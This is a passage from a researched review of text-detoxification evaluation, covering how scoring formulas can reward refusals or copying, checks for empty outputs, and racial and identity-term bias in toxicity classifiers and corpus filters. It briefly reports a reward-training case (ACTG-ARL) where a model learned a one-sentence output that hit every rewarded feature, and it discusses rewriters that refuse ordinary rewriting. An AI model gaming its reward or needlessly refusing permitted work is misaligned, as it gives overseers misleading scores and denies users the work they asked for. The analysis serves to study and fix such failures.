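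The evidence on the strongest models tested points more to excessive rewriting than to refusal. In June 2026, Alimova and colleagues reported that GPT-5 Chat averaged 0.73 for similarity to the source on the 2025 Tatar test and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.77, compared with 0.94 for human rewrites. Both models scored about 0.90 for non-toxicity. Deleting listed words earned a joint score of 0.579, ahead of Claude at 0.562 and GPT-5 at 0.539, but both models beat deletion on a second Tatar test.

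Alimova and colleagues conclude that most of the commercial models change the text too much, and suspect that they don't know Tatar slang well enough. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the human annotators were told to change as little as possible, and a similarity score favours light edits. The prompt also asked the models for minimal changes, but it gave "You're mistaken!" as an example output. A low average similarity could come from a few refusals or from many loose paraphrases. The evidence covers models only up to Claude Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how the strongest current models behave.

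### How a score can reward a refusal

A weighted sum lets a high score for civility make up for a missing message. *AMEND*, the 2026 system with separate critics, ranks acceptable rewrites by

U = 0.55(1 − T) + 0.30S + 0.15F,

where T is toxicity, S is similarity and F is fluency, all from 0 to 1. Suppose someone used this formula alone. A refusal with T = 0, S = 0 and F = 1 would score

0.55 + 0 + 0.15 = 0.70.

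A faithful rewrite of an angry complaint might have T = 0.5, S = 0.9 and F = 0.95, and would score

0.275 + 0.27 + 0.1425 = 0.6875.

The refusal scores higher, 0.70 to about 0.69. Because the similarity term is worth at most 0.30, even a perfectly faithful and fluent rewrite scores lower than the refusal once its toxicity exceeds 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55. A classifier could easily assign that toxicity score to a civil sentence that still accuses somebody of something.

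The weights also matter less than they seem to if one score varies little. Park points out that a weight sets only the nominal mix of two measures. With BERTScore as the similarity measure, a refusal might get 0.84 instead of 0, so losing the message would lower the combined score by 0.30 × 0.16, or about 0.05.

Multiplying the three scores keeps high scores on two of them from making up for a zero on the third. With the original numbers, the refusal gets 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 and the faithful rewrite gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.43. But the result depends on whether the scores are multiplied before or after they are averaged across outputs. A system that copies half its toxic inputs and refuses the rest, with perfect fluency, gets 0 if the scores are multiplied for each output first, but 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 if they are averaged first.

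| | Non-toxicity | Similarity | Fluency | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied inputs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Refused inputs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average of each column | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the three averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Multiplying the three scores within each sentence and then averaging gives 0, which is right, since the system never produced an acceptable rewrite.

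Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, showed that averaging each score over all sentences before combining them could make a useless system look like the best one. They studied other kinds of style transfer, including making informal sentences formal. Their dummy system copied 40% of its inputs and answered the others with a random formal sentence. It scored 58.9 out of 100 on the geometric mean of the three average scores, slightly above two published systems at 58.7 and 58.5. When Krishna and colleagues multiplied the three scores for each sentence before averaging, the dummy fell to 7.3 and the published systems scored 20.0 and 18.6. Only three of the 23 papers they surveyed had combined the scores sentence by sentence.

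Detoxification research now mostly calculates a joint score for each output and then averages those scores, but the older method of multiplying the average scores remained in use for some time. The joint scores for DetoxLLM and Llama-2-Chat in 2024 match the product of their averages. The choice of method makes little difference for Llama-2-Chat, because nearly all its outputs were both non-toxic and fluent, so similarity determines its joint score either way. The choice matters more for systems that leave many texts nearly unchanged, because their most similar outputs also tend to be their most toxic.

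Scoring each sentence separately doesn't fully solve the copying problem, since classifiers usually give a probability rather than a yes-or-no label. The unedited toxic French texts in SynthDetoxM average 0.583 for non-toxicity. A system that copied them all would have a similarity of 1, so the product of its two scores would average 0.583, not far below the 0.624 for the dataset's own rewrites. In German, where the classifier is more confident, copying would score 0.389, compared with 0.675 for the rewrites. This helps explain how unchanged toxic texts could average 0.482 on the joint score for six languages in the 2025 competition.

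Krishna and colleagues avoid most of this by scoring style and fluency as pass or fail. A system that copied every informal sentence scored only 4.2 out of 100 under their rule. In detoxification, however, a good rewrite scores zero if the classifier mistakenly flags it as toxic.

### How reward training can find the same shortcut

Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise its score, so the model can learn to exploit any flaw in the scoring. This could happen in *Text Detoxification*, where the model writes four candidate rewrites of each toxic sentence and a reward formula scores them. Training then makes candidates that score above the average of the four more likely and those that score below it less likely.

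The reward is five times the non-toxicity score plus the similarity score. A refusal with non-toxicity 1 and similarity 0 earns 5.0. A faithful rewrite with similarity 0.9 earns 5.65 if its non-toxicity is 0.95, but only 4.65 if its non-toxicity is 0.75. The refusal earns more whenever the classifier scores the rewrite's non-toxicity below 0.82. If most of a model's attempts at a faithful rewrite fall below this level, training will push it towards refusing.

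In the experiment, reward training didn't teach the model to score well by saying nothing. Reward training alone reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusals from 278 to 99 of the 671 test sentences, probably because most ParaDetox sentences have an easy civil version that the classifier accepts with high confidence, so similarity determines which candidate scores highest. The paper reports no refusals from the version that learned from human rewrites before reward training. Raising the weight on non-toxicity from 1 to 7 didn't cause a collapse either, and similarity fell only from 84.5 to 82.6 out of 100. Learning from human rewrites first probably helped, because reward training also penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point, which was a model that already rewrote sentences.

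In the same experiment, whether training seems to improve the model depends on how researchers count refusals. *Text Detoxification* counts them as failures, and by that measure reward training alone raised the non-toxic share of outputs from 58.3% to 78.1%. If refusals had counted as non-toxic outputs, the share would have fallen from 99.7% to 92.8%.

*ACTG-ARL* (2025) describes a clear case of this shortcut in another task, where a model was trained to write scientific abstracts that match eight requested features, such as the field, the organism and the sample size. The reward checked each feature separately, and the model learned to write one very short sentence that mentioned all eight. It got a perfect score for an abstract with almost none of the expected detail. A detoxifier with a reward based on keywords could similarly produce "My landlord, my deposit".

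A different reward can remove the incentive. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) uses the harmonic mean of a style score and a content score, 2ab/(a + b), which is 0 if either score is 0. For content, a second model tries to reconstruct the source from the rewrite. It could hardly recover the tenant's post from "Everyone deserves to be treated with respect", so the reward for that platitude would be close to 0. But a faithful rewrite could also lose some reward, because it doesn't indicate which swear words the source contained.

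### Requiring fidelity before toxicity counts

*AMEND* keeps the weighted sum but applies it only to candidates that meet minimum scores for similarity and fluency. A language model writes three versions of each text: one with minimal edits, one with a more civil tone and one that paraphrases freely. The same model, acting as three separate critics, scores each version for toxicity, similarity and fluency without being shown which instruction produced it. *AMEND* rejects any candidate with similarity below 0.72 or fluency below 0.70, however civil it is.

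With these limits, the refusal that scored 0.70 can't be selected, because its similarity is 0. If every candidate fails, *AMEND* accepts none and records the one that came closest to passing as a starting point for repair. This is better than publishing a platitude, but somebody still has to decide whether to show the original, hide it or ask the writer.

The minimum standards are less effective against over-softening. Suppose a faithful candidate has T = 0.20, S = 0.95 and F = 0.95, while a blander one has T = 0.02, S = 0.73 and the same fluency. Both pass, but the bland version scores 0.90 and the faithful one 0.87, because the formula again gives toxicity the most weight. The protection also depends on how the critic scores similarity. If it gives "I was a little disappointed about my deposit" a similarity of 0.75, the sentence meets the system's standard even though it omits the tenant's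 accusations.

*AEGIS*, from July 2026, also sets limits for toxicity and fidelity, but uses them to send a rewrite back for revision, for up to three rounds, until the rewrite meets both. It measures fidelity with metrics such as BERTScore. A model that often refuses can average 0.84 on BERTScore, so the fidelity limit would have to be well above that to catch refusals.

*AMEND*'s results are encouraging but don't show that the minimum standards caused them. Its final version, AMEND Lite, allows one repair round aimed at any remaining toxic words. On 100 English inputs from ParaDetox, it had a joint score of 0.660, compared with 0.611 for an earlier version that could run three full rounds. The 95% interval for the improvement was 0.021 to 0.079. AMEND Lite also made 28% fewer requests to the model. In a separate test on another 100 inputs, choosing among the three versions raised the joint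 score to 0.589, from 0.539 for the best single instruction, but that test changed both the number of candidates and the selection method. No comparison removes only the minimum standards, so their separate effect is unknown.

All the experiments used a single small model, a compressed 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The scoring is also crude. An output counts as non-toxic if it contains no word from a list, and its content score is its word overlap with a human rewrite. All the inputs contained listed words, so the experiments didn't test contempt expressed in clean language.

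A simple baseline shows how much this scoring can reward deletion. The baseline masked every listed word and scored a perfect 1.0 for non-toxicity and 0.745 for word overlap, close to AMEND Lite's 0.758. Its joint score was only 0.276 because its fluency was 0.371, and the fluency measure penalises visible markers such as "[REMOVED]". If it had deleted the words without leaving a marker and matched AMEND Lite's fluency of 0.987, its joint score would have been about 0.74, higher than that of any version of *AMEND*.

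*AMEND* may also have failed in the opposite way, by leaving toxic text unchanged. It skips rewriting when its critic classifies an input as already safe, and presumably returns that input as it was. The earlier version skipped rewriting in 24 of 300 runs, although every input contained a listed toxic word. Some of those words may have been harmless in context.

### A procedure for catching say-nothing outputs

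No single test catches every kind of output that says nothing, and a system can pass one test but badly fail another. The tests below are ordered roughly by the effort they take. Several are standard practice, while others are proposals that nobody has yet validated for detoxification.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score dummy systems | Scoring rules that reward copying, deletion or refusal | Faults in a real system's outputs | Established for copying and deletion, proposed for refusals |
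| Score each sentence before averaging | Systems that copy some texts and refuse others | Losses that the similarity score can't detect | Established |
| Check for refusals and short outputs | Blanks, refusals and fragments | Platitudes and topic changes of normal length | Refusal checks are established, the length check is a proposal |
| Match outputs to sources | Platitudes and topic changes | Copies, and softened or reversed claims | Proposal |
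| Ask questions about the source | Missing facts, accusations and opinions | Anything nobody thought to ask | Question metrics are established, this version is a proposal |
| Include harmless inputs | Needless edits and refusals | Copies, and any damage to toxic texts | In occasional use |

Dang and D'Elia describe two useful dummy systems from the 2025 competition: Duplicate, which returns the toxic source, and Delete, which removes listed words. Three more are easy to add: one that always refuses, one that always gives the same platitude, and one that alternates between copying and refusing. Krishna and colleagues use a similar example, a Shakespeare-style system that answers every input with "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" If any dummy scores close to a real system, the scoring needs fixing before anyone compares models. The dummies also provide a baseline that BERTScore and cosine similarity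 lack, by showing how each metric scores an output that says nothing.

Researchers should multiply the scores within each sentence before averaging, and give refusals and blanks a score of 0, since a similarity metric may not. They should also report how many outputs received 0 and why. An average of 0.6 could come from a system that rewrites everything moderately well or from one that rewrites most texts very well and refuses the rest, and these problems need different fixes.

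Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" is an easy way to detect refusals, but it is unreliable because a refusal can take many forms and a real post can contain an apology. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a study of language models that edit social media posts, found that a model judge worked better than keyword matching. The judge checks whether the output could itself be a social media post, and counts it as a refusal if it instead addresses the user, is empty, or is gibberish. Moskovskiy and colleagues likewise used a separate classifier to remove refusals from their data. "Everyone deserves to be treated with respect" would pass the judge's check, since people do post such things.

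The study of edited posts removed refusals from its analysis, which made sense for measuring how editing shifts opinions. A detoxification benchmark should include refusals, because otherwise a system could raise its average score by refusing the hardest texts.

A length check could flag outputs with fewer than half as many words as the source. ParaDetox's human rewrites were only about 14% shorter than their sources on average, so a cut of more than half is unusual. But a sentence made mostly of swearing may have a very short faithful version, so a person should read the flagged outputs before counting them as failures.

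**Matching outputs to sources.** A judge, either a person or a language model, sees one output and ten toxic texts, one of which is the true source. The judge has to pick it. An output that kept the message should be easy to match, while a platitude should leave the judge guessing. Guessing is right one time in ten, so the raw accuracy a needs a correction:

(a − 0.1) / 0.9.

The judge sees each output and chooses which of ten texts was the input. If a system refuses 30% of its inputs and the judge matches all the other outputs correctly, the judge will be right about 73% of the time, because it will guess correctly for about a tenth of the refusals. Correcting for chance gives a score of 0.70. The 2019 reward based on reconstruction uses a similar idea, but choosing among ten texts is easier to score and doesn't require the judge to guess the missing swear words.

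The difficulty of the test depends largely on the decoys. If they were nine posts about football, a judge could match almost any output that mentions a landlord. If they were nine other complaints about landlords, the output would have to mention the deposit, and adding a decoy in which a roommate kept the money would require it to say who kept it. Even then, a judge might correctly match "I was a little disappointed about my deposit", which drops both accusations. An unchanged copy of the original will always pass, so the result means little without the non-toxicity score.

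An evaluator can write questions about the source and have a judge answer them from the output alone, with the option to say it doesn't know. For the tenant's post, the questions might be who kept the deposit, how much they kept, whether the writer accuses anyone of lying, and whether the writer is angry. The evaluator should first put the questions to a judge with no text and discard any it answers correctly, because a good guess can make a blank output look informative. The questions must also leave out anything detoxification is supposed to remove. Asking which insult the tenant used would penalise every successful rewrite.

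Existing question-based metrics mostly check facts. The questions about lying and anger extend the method to opinion and feeling, which over-softening removes first. The method depends on who writes the questions, and a language model might be as likely to omit the accusation of lying as the model that deleted it. Either model might also refuse to process the toxic source, so testers need to count refusals separately.

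**Harmless inputs.** A rewriter should return a civil sentence unchanged. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) includes a detoxification prompt with this rule, and the Tatar prompt includes a remark about the beautiful weather that should stay the same. Agbeyangi reported how many non-toxic sentences his system preserved. The most useful test inputs are less obviously harmless: an angry complaint without swearing, a political criticism, a report of abuse, or an ordinary sentence about religion or nationality. Testers can count exact copies automatically and read the rest, since a corrected comma matters less than a missing accusation. A system that copies everything would get a perfect score, so the test also needs toxic inputs that require a change.

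## Why toxicity classifiers flag dialects and identity terms

A rewriter may damage a harmless sentence because a toxicity classifier has rated it toxic. In African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday." *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective API, a free classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, rated the first sentence 95% toxic and the second 6%.

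Errors like this reach a rewriter in several steps:

1. Some groups receive far more abuse online than others, so the words that name them often appear in abusive text.
2. Researchers who need toxic examples go looking for them, often by searching for slurs. The search also finds friendly uses of the same words.
3. Paid annotators label each text, usually without knowing who wrote it or to whom.
4. The classifier learns whichever words best predict the labels, including group names and dialect words.
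5. A rewriter uses the classifier to find toxic words, choose between candidates or earn a reward, and so changes those words too.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists the online population, the annotators and the sampling method as possible causes, and any of them could be enough by itself.

Suppose a benchmark used Perspective's scores for the non-toxicity part of the joint score. Returning "I saw his ass yesterday" unchanged would score 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05. If "I saw him yesterday" had a similarity of 0.8, it would score 0.94 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.75, so losing an ordinary AAE construction would count as a large improvement. Most studies of these errors test classifiers, though, so they show which texts a rewriter is likely to treat as toxic but not what it would do to them.

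### Identity terms that appear mostly in abuse

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the error to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If the training data had the same share of toxic comments as the test sample (9.6%), then roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), and a model that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would be right more often than not. The same calculation gives about 6% for "heterosexual".

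All of those labels could be correct, but the training data had too few comments in which people mentioned being gay without being insulted. Only about 640 comments contained the word "gay".

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues inserted identity terms into templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]". This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term t, they compared the false positive rate (the share of non-toxic sentences that the classifier flags) with the rate for all terms together, and added up the differences:

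Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

A classifier that treats all the terms alike scores 0. So does one that flags everything, which is why they also measured how well the classifier separates toxic from non-toxic text.

They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. They matched the passages to the comments in length because toxic comments tend to be short. The sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the improvement didn't come from extra data alone. With 51 terms, a single model's sum can't exceed 51, so these figures are presumably totals across the ten models they trained for each version. In that case, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

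This helps, but only partly, because the added passages are encyclopedia prose. A classifier could learn that "gay" is harmless in an article about marriage law and still flag it in a joke between friends.

### AAE and the people who label it

Adding harmless examples helps much less if annotators label them as offensive. Sap and colleagues looked for this problem in two widely used collections of tweets. The smaller one has 24,783 tweets, collected starting from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech, and annotators labelled 77% of them offensive. The more likely a tweet was to be in African American English (AAE), the more likely annotators were to call it offensive (a correlation of 0.42). In the larger collection (about 100,000 tweets), the correlation between AAE and the label "abusive" was 0.35.

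Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on AAE and on white-aligned English (WAE), researchers' term for US English statistically associated with white speakers.

| Error on held-out tweets | AAE | WAE |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller collection: wrongly flagged as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Larger collection: wrongly flagged as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Larger collection: wrongly passed as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

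The last row includes spam as well as abuse, but it shows that the classifier both under-flagged WAE and over-flagged AAE.

Overall accuracy does not reveal any of this. The classifier trained on the smaller collection was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on WAE (87.5%), presumably because annotators had labeled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier usually did the same.

The 46.3% covers tweets that the annotators had not labelled offensive, so bad labels on those tweets can't explain it. The classifier had apparently learned a general link between AAE and offence and applied it even where the annotators had not. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) argues that a model can learn and amplify such a link even from perfect labels. Dialect words therefore have the same sampling problem as "gay", in addition to the labelling problem. The pattern also extends beyond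 two collections. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of tweets, and all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for AAE.

To find out how much the annotators contributed, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under each of three conditions, with different workers in each. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet said an AAE tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings, compared with 33.1% for those who also saw the dialect and 30.1% for those told to consider the author's race. Workers said AAE tweets offended them personally in 26.9% of ratings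 when they saw only the tweet and 18.0% when told to consider race. Seeing the dialect did not significantly change their answers to this second question.

So part of the problem is what annotators know. But the experiment doesn't show that the lower figures are correct, since it had no separate judgments from AAE speakers to compare them with. About 75% of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that telling annotators about an author's background can also reinforce their biases.

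Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' own beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Perspective's scores for anti-Black language agreed more with these people's ratings than with other annotators'. This is harder to correct when annotators are recruited on Mechanical Turk, where speakers of varieties other than AAE are overrepresented, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021).

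### How researchers guess a tweet's dialect

Sap and colleagues did not ask the people who wrote those tweets which dialect they were using, but estimated it with a model that Blodgett and colleagues published in 2016. Blodgett and colleagues trained the model on 60 million tweets with location data, combined with US census figures on race and ethnicity. It identifies words typical of tweets from places with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents, and gives a new tweet a probability for each category. In their largest comparison, Sap and colleagues counted a tweet as AAE or WAE only if the probability exceeded 80%.

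This method is contestable because it infers a person's dialect from the population of their neighbourhood. It also relies on vocabulary, so it could miss a tweet that combines AAE grammar with ordinary words. Many African Americans don't write AAE in every setting, some never do, and other people use it too. In a set of tweets from users who had reported their race, the correlation between the AAE estimate and being African American was only 0.21.

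A bigger difficulty, which the 2022 survey points out, is that certain slurs and swear words are associated with both AAE and toxicity labels. If the dialect model and the annotators react to the same few words, their judgments will correlate partly because of those words. The 0.42 correlation may therefore reflect a handful of words more than the dialect as a whole. This doesn't make the annotators right, since AAE speakers often use those words without hostility.

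Self-reported race offers a check that doesn't depend on the dialect model. Sap and colleagues ran their classifiers on 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey participants. The classifier trained on the smaller collection gave tweets by African American authors an average probability of 20.0% for "offensive", compared with 13.5% for white authors. For tweets sorted by inferred dialect, the figures were 38.7% and 18.5%. The gap is smaller by self-reported race, as expected if many of the African American authors' tweets weren't in AAE.

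Both comparisons depend on the assumption that the average tweet is equally toxic in each group, which Sap and colleagues acknowledge they can't verify. The 46.3% figure doesn't depend on that assumption, because it covers only tweets without an "offensive" label. It is the strongest evidence in the study, though it still depends on the dialect estimates.

### Reclaimed slurs and in-group talk

Reclaimed slurs and friendly insults are even harder to classify without information about the writer. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, drew on research into "mock impoliteness", a playful rudeness among some LGBTQ people that helps them cope with hostility. Their best-known result is that Perspective ranked tweets by contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* as more toxic than tweets by white nationalists.

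The ranking makes more sense if toxicity means rude words, since drag queens may well swear more and a white nationalist can argue for racial exclusion without swearing. But a platform that used the ranking to decide whose posts to rewrite would rewrite the drag queens' posts first. The ranking also doesn't show which tweets Perspective misjudged, because some of the drag queens' tweets may have been hostile.

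In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) collected tweets that used a slur in a potentially non-derogatory way, all by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned these tweets into 109 templates and inserted eight different slurs. Six gender-queer annotators then judged whether each post would be harmful if a member of the group had written it, and if an outsider had. They judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if a member had written them and 82.4% if an outsider had.

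Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the posts that were harmful when written by a member, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful. Telling it that the author was a member and showing it four worked examples raised that share to 31%. The same changes raised LLaMA 2's share from 19% to 40%. By contrast, the classifiers Perspective and Detoxify missed more than half of the posts that the annotators considered harmful when written by outsiders.

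Some posts made the writer's membership in the group obvious, for example by using "us". On 464 of these, only about 5% of GPT-3.5's flags were correct, and Dorn and colleagues conclude that models are particularly likely to misjudge such posts. A simpler explanation for the drop is that very few of these posts were harmful (the published figures fit 15 of the 464), so most flags would be wrong. A rough calculation from the same figures suggests that GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60% of the harmless posts in this set, compared with about 80% across all the posts, so it seems to have made some use of the clues to membership, though not nearly enough.

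These error rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday uses of reclaimed slurs, because Dorn and colleagues selected tweets that Detoxify had already rated highly toxic. The models are also several generations old.

### Whether debiasing solves the problem

Researchers have tried many ways to train fairer classifiers, and some work to a degree. One method in the 2022 survey measures how strongly each two-word phrase is associated with each label, and reduced bias against tweets in Black-oriented dialect on two datasets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* describes an adversarial method, which trains a classifier to detect abuse while suppressing signs of AAE in the information it uses. This method needs an estimate of each tweet's dialect, so it inherits the weaknesses of those estimates.

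Zhou and colleagues (2021) tested several existing methods for preventing biased behaviour linked to dialect and individual words, and found that they had only limited success. One method trains the main classifier alongside a deliberately biased one, so that the main classifier gains less from relying on the cues the biased one uses. But if annotators have labelled a friendly AAE greeting as offensive, a classifier still has to label it offensive to match its training data. If the test data has the same labels, the correct answer will be scored as an error.

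Correcting the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few examples of AAE tweets converted into WAE, had it convert others, and used the conversions to correct the original labels. They reasoned that a tweet and its WAE equivalent should have the same label. This method addresses the cause more directly, but it depends on GPT-3 preserving the tweet's meaning. If the conversion drops an insult, an abusive tweet may be labeled non-toxic, and if GPT-3 mistranslates a joke, a harmless tweet may keep its toxic label.

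A language model can in principle avoid some of these problems, because its prompt can include explanations of AAE and reclaimed slurs, as well as the conversation so far. There is little evidence on whether current models do so. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, published in October 2026, still relies on studies from 2018 to 2022 for its argument about dialect and identity. Im and colleagues' 2026 study doesn't settle the question, because it measured refusals rather than toxicity judgments. The available evidence doesn't establish that today's moderators share GPT-3.5's error rates or that better models have removed the bias.

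### What replaces Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after December 31, 2026, and offers no direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers and to filter training data in 29, so its errors have affected steering and filtering as well as moderation.

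Rewriting research more often uses classifiers that researchers can run themselves. Logacheva and colleagues scored ParaDetox systems with a RoBERTa model trained on Jigsaw's comment collections, and the PAN competitions used a multilingual classifier based on XLM-R. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was also trained on Jigsaw data. According to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, and it may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Researchers who replace Perspective with such a classifier therefore keep much of the same definition of toxicity.

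Using related classifiers for training and grading makes the errors hard to notice. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers who labeled training data with Perspective, trained models on those labels and then graded the models with Perspective. The same thing can happen in rewriting if one classifier selects the "toxic" sentences, rewards the rewriter and scores the results. A rewriter that removes AAE will then do well in both training and evaluation.

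Perspective's scores also changed without notice. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%. "I saw his ass yesterday" may no longer have scored 95% by 2026, and nobody will be able to check after the shutdown. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to compare new results with them, but can't use them to find the causes of Perspective's bias against AAE, because Jigsaw didn't document who the annotators were or what instructions they had.

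They recommend open models with fixed versions for new work. Some newer models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, take a written definition of what to flag, so a developer could state that a reclaimed slur isn't an attack. But the definition depends on whoever writes the prompt, and researchers record prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw recorded versions of its model.

### The case against a more lenient classifier

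Davidson and colleagues point out that when classifiers over-flag a group's speech, that group is often a target of the abuse the classifiers are supposed to catch. A gay man may want his own posts left alone and also want a platform to deal with people who use slurs against him. If developers raise the score at which a classifier flags a text, it will flag fewer of his posts but also miss more of the attacks. That would be a serious problem, because Perspective and Detoxify already missed most of the harmful posts by outsiders in Dorn and colleagues' test.

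This is a good argument against raising the threshold, but it doesn't justify the existing errors. Flagging "I am a gay man" doesn't protect gay people. When Dixon and colleagues added training examples, false positive rates became more even across identity terms, and the classifier got slightly better at separating toxic from non-toxic templates. Better training data can therefore help both people who mention their identity and people who are attacked for it.

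Information about the author can do the same for slurs. When Dorn and colleagues told GPT-3.5 whether the author belonged to the targeted group, it caught 80% of the posts that were harmful when written by an outsider, up from 64%, and wrongly flagged fewer posts by members. But a platform would need to know an author's sexuality or gender identity to use this method. Hartmann and colleagues warn that collecting this information creates privacy risks for the people least able to bear them.

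## What filtering and steered generation remove from minority language

A biased filter removes harmless documents from a model's training data, and biased steering pushes a model away from harmless words. Both can make the model worse at understanding and writing the English that minority groups use.

### How to measure disproportionate removal

A filter removes text disproportionately when it discards a larger share of one group's harmless text than of another's, which means its false positive rate is higher for the first group. The share of all documents removed can differ between groups even when the filter makes no mistakes. If 10% of one group's documents and 5% of another's are toxic, a perfect filter removes twice as large a share of the first group's documents, but its false positive rate is 0 for both. Calculating the false positive rate requires independent judgments of which documents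 are toxic. Making those judgments for millions of web pages takes a lot of work, so most audits report raw removal rates, which count toxic and harmless documents together.

Which of two filters looks more uneven can depend on whether researchers divide or subtract the removal rates for two groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web text that mentioned identifiable people. A profanity classifier removed 0.89% of the mentions of Western women and 0.21% of those of Western men. A quality filter that keeps pages resembling those popular on Reddit removed 33.1% of the mentions of Western women and 44.6% of those of Western men. The profanity classifier is far more uneven by ratio (4.2 against 1.3), but the quality filter is more uneven by difference (11.5 percentage points against 0.7). An audit should report both, because the ratio measures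 how unequally a filter treats two groups and the difference reflects how much text that inequality affects.

### The C4 blocklist

The best-known audit is of C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web pages that Google used to train its T5 model. C4 excludes every page that contained a word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. It includes slurs and pornographic terms, but also the word "sex".

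In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which is under 8% of the pages but 21% of the words. The removed pages were therefore on average more than three times as long as the rest, and a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 of the clusters, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters covered medicine, law, politics, religion and infant care.

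To see which identities the blocklist affected, they searched for 22 sets of identity terms and calculated how strongly each was associated with removal:

PMI = log [P(removed | term) / P(removed)].

This score, called pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of a ratio, and it is positive when the blocklist removes pages with the term more often than pages in general. Words for sexual orientations, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", scored higher than words for races and ethnicities. In a small sample checked by hand, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual, including pages about same-sex marriage and dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore of the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, but it also removed a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people's lives.

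The differences between dialects were larger. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled as AAE and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of WAE documents and 7.2% of the rest. The removal rate for AAE was 6.8 times the rate for WAE, a difference of almost 36 percentage points. These raw rates don't account for differences in toxicity, because nobody judged which documents were toxic.

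### Whether the dialect labels can be trusted

Dodge and colleagues labelled each page with the dialect model that infers AAE from the vocabulary of tweets in different neighbourhoods. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count with the same model and found 447,032 pages labelled AAE without the blocklist and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. Three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics then read a sample of the pages. They found recognisable features of AAE in only 45% of the pages that the model rated 50–60% likely to be AAE, and in 23% of those it rated more than 90% likely. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

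With labels this poor, the audit's 42% figure alone tells us little about how much AAE the blocklist removed. Suppose 40% of the labelled pages really were AAE. The blocklist could have reached 42% overall by removing all of those pages and about 3% of the mislabelled ones, or by removing no AAE pages and 70% of the mislabelled ones.

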